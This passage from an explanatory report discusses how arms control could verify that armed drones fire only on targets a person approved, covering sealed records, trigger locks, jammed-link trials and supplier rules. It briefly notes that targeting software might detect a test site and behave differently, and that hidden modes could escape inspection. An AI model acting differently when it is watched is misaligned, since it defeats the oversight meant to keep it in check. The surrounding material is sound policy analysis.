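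Suppose the example drone's operator approves a truck as a target at 14:05:10 and the drone fires two seconds later. The console's hash is timestamped 14:05:10, and the copy on the drone shows that the console and drone were in contact. If the drone fires again at 14:26 and no hash matches that shot, the owner has to explain why. The video might also show that an operator approved 40 vehicles in a minute.

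Altmann suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones. If 10 of 1,000 attacks lacked a proper human command, checking 50 at random would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and checking 200 would give about 89%. These figures assume that the glass boxes recorded every attack. But a state could keep unregistered drones, or have an operator press the button for targets that software had really chosen. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

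If jamming cuts the link just after the operator approves an attack on a truck, the hash never reaches the drone, so the drone's glass box has the same gap as it would after an autonomous attack. The console still holds a sealed approval, but investigators would need the drone's video to see whether it hit that truck, and a drone that explodes on impact destroys its video. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station just before they strike, but jamming would block that transmission.

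Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. Governments have stronger reasons to object to sharing the records, which could reveal how well their sensors work or show a strike that killed the wrong people. The scheme therefore lets them delay sharing the records, perhaps for months, until the information no longer affects the fighting.

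A much looser form of record-keeping already has some support. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 35 of the 80 states represented at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026 signed recommendations that included documenting decisions to keep accountability traceable. The United States and China did not sign.

### A lock on the trigger

A hardware lock could prevent an unauthorised attack, which records can reveal only afterwards. The operator's console would sign each firing command with a secret digital key, and a tamper-resistant chip on the drone would check the signature. The chip would keep the missile from launching unless the signature was valid, whatever the targeting software did.

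*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips that could support such a lock, either by reporting how a machine is using them or by blocking forbidden actions. Blocking gives a firmer guarantee, because an owner can stop the reports at any time. But the paper calls the military use of these chips "quite speculative". An army might swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out, and foreign inspectors might be unable to check its installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

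*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system that could require both a commander and a legal officer to approve certain kinds of engagement in advance. Some of its other checks run only when the link returns, which for the example drone could be after the attack.

How much a lock restricts a drone depends on which commands it accepts. If the operator can sign a command before take-off that allows attacks on "any military truck in this area", the drone can search by itself with a valid signature. If every command has to name one truck, the chip can check the signature but not whether the vehicle on camera is that truck. But a chip can easily count shots and measure time, so it could enforce a limit of one shot within two minutes of losing the link.

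Armies would resist a lock that needed a fresh signature for every shot, because an enemy could then disarm their drones by jamming them. They would also worry that an enemy might find a way to trigger the lock.

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements would not cover the drone's targeting software. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, which rely on measures such as inspectors, cameras and checks on chips inside monitored facilities. The targeting software runs on a chip aboard the drone, which operates outside those facilities.

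### Trials with the link cut

Inspectors could also jam the drone over a range full of dummy vehicles and see what it attacked. To check whether it pursues only approved targets, they could approve one truck, hide it, and then drive out a similar one. If the drone attacked the second truck, that would show it can switch to a target nobody approved.

Rival governments have shared test data before. Under START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side shared almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each side also had to provide any playback equipment needed to interpret the data. Altmann recommends letting inspectors observe military manoeuvres, as some European agreements on conventional forces have allowed.

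Unlike a missile's range, a drone's software is easy to change overnight, so a test may not show how the drone will behave later. The software might also detect that it is at a test site and behave differently. To catch later changes, inspectors could take a hash of the tested software and compare it with hashes from drones picked at random in the field. They would not need to read the code, but the owner could still keep another version ready for wartime.

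Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic about detecting large programmes, because powerful autonomous weapons will probably need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. This argument is good for a swarm built to destroy tanks but weaker for a fallback mode on a drone that already recognises vehicles and fires missiles, since the drone's makers could do much of the testing with a person nominally in charge.

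Governments would be especially reluctant to allow trials under jamming. Fujimoto and Benz discuss the common objection that arms control can expose a country's military weaknesses to its adversaries. Inspectors in these trials would be studying one of those weaknesses directly, and could learn which signals break the link, how long the drone waits before reacting and where it goes next. A neutral organisation could publish only whether the drone passed, but the owner would have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

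### Rules for suppliers

A government can check its own weapons much more thoroughly than foreign inspectors can, particularly before it pays for them. A briefing note on UNODA's page for the 2026 Geneva talks describes procurement as the stage when requirements for human-machine interaction take shape. A contract could require the supplier to leave out the area search, share the results of tests with the link cut, and report every later change to the fallback.

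According to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, a check at purchase may not stay valid. Under an arrangement called "AI as a service", the supplier keeps updating the software after delivery. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that companies measure AI product timelines in weeks or months. If updates arrived every two weeks, a drone would receive about six during a three-month review. Even a review that kept pace would be incomplete, because tests of machine-learning systems show only some of the ways they might fail.

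Goussac and Boulanin recommend in their report that governments publish clear expectations for suppliers. Outsiders would then know what a government had asked for, but not whether suppliers had delivered it. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) warns governments against depending too heavily on companies to make military AI lawful by design. Supplier rules also would not stop a government from secretly ordering the mode.

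A wartime government may resist even its own procurement rules if they slow down updates. SIPRI notes that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures.

### Which rules are easiest to check?

Rules that limit what a weapon visibly does after its link fails are much easier to check than rules about what it could do or what its makers intended.

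| Rule | Best available check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No firing after the link fails | A trial with the link cut, or a lock that needs a fresh command | Later software changes or a swapped chip |
| One shot at most, within two minutes of losing the link | A trial, or a chip that counts shots and measures time | Neither limit controls what the shot hits |
| Only targets that a person approved | Sealed records and the drone's own video | A jammed drone may destroy its video |
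| No software that can select targets | Inspection of the code | Hidden modes and later updates |
| No weapon intended to select targets alone | Contracts, manuals and training | Most of the evidence comes from the maker or owner |

An inspector can check a ban on firing after the link fails just by watching whether the drone fires in a test. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether two trucks are the same or what an engineer intended. But the ban would also stop a drone from continuing to a target that a pilot had already chosen, which is how many Ukrainian drones get through jamming. Limits on time and the number of shots would allow those attacks and are almost as easy to check, so armies are more likely to accept them.

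Even these checks depend on governments letting inspectors in. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Inspection rights can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

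A rule can work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding laser weapons, although neither ban has compliance measures. But those weapons can leave distinctive injuries that a doctor could recognise, whereas a destroyed truck doesn't show whether a person or the weapon selected it as a target.
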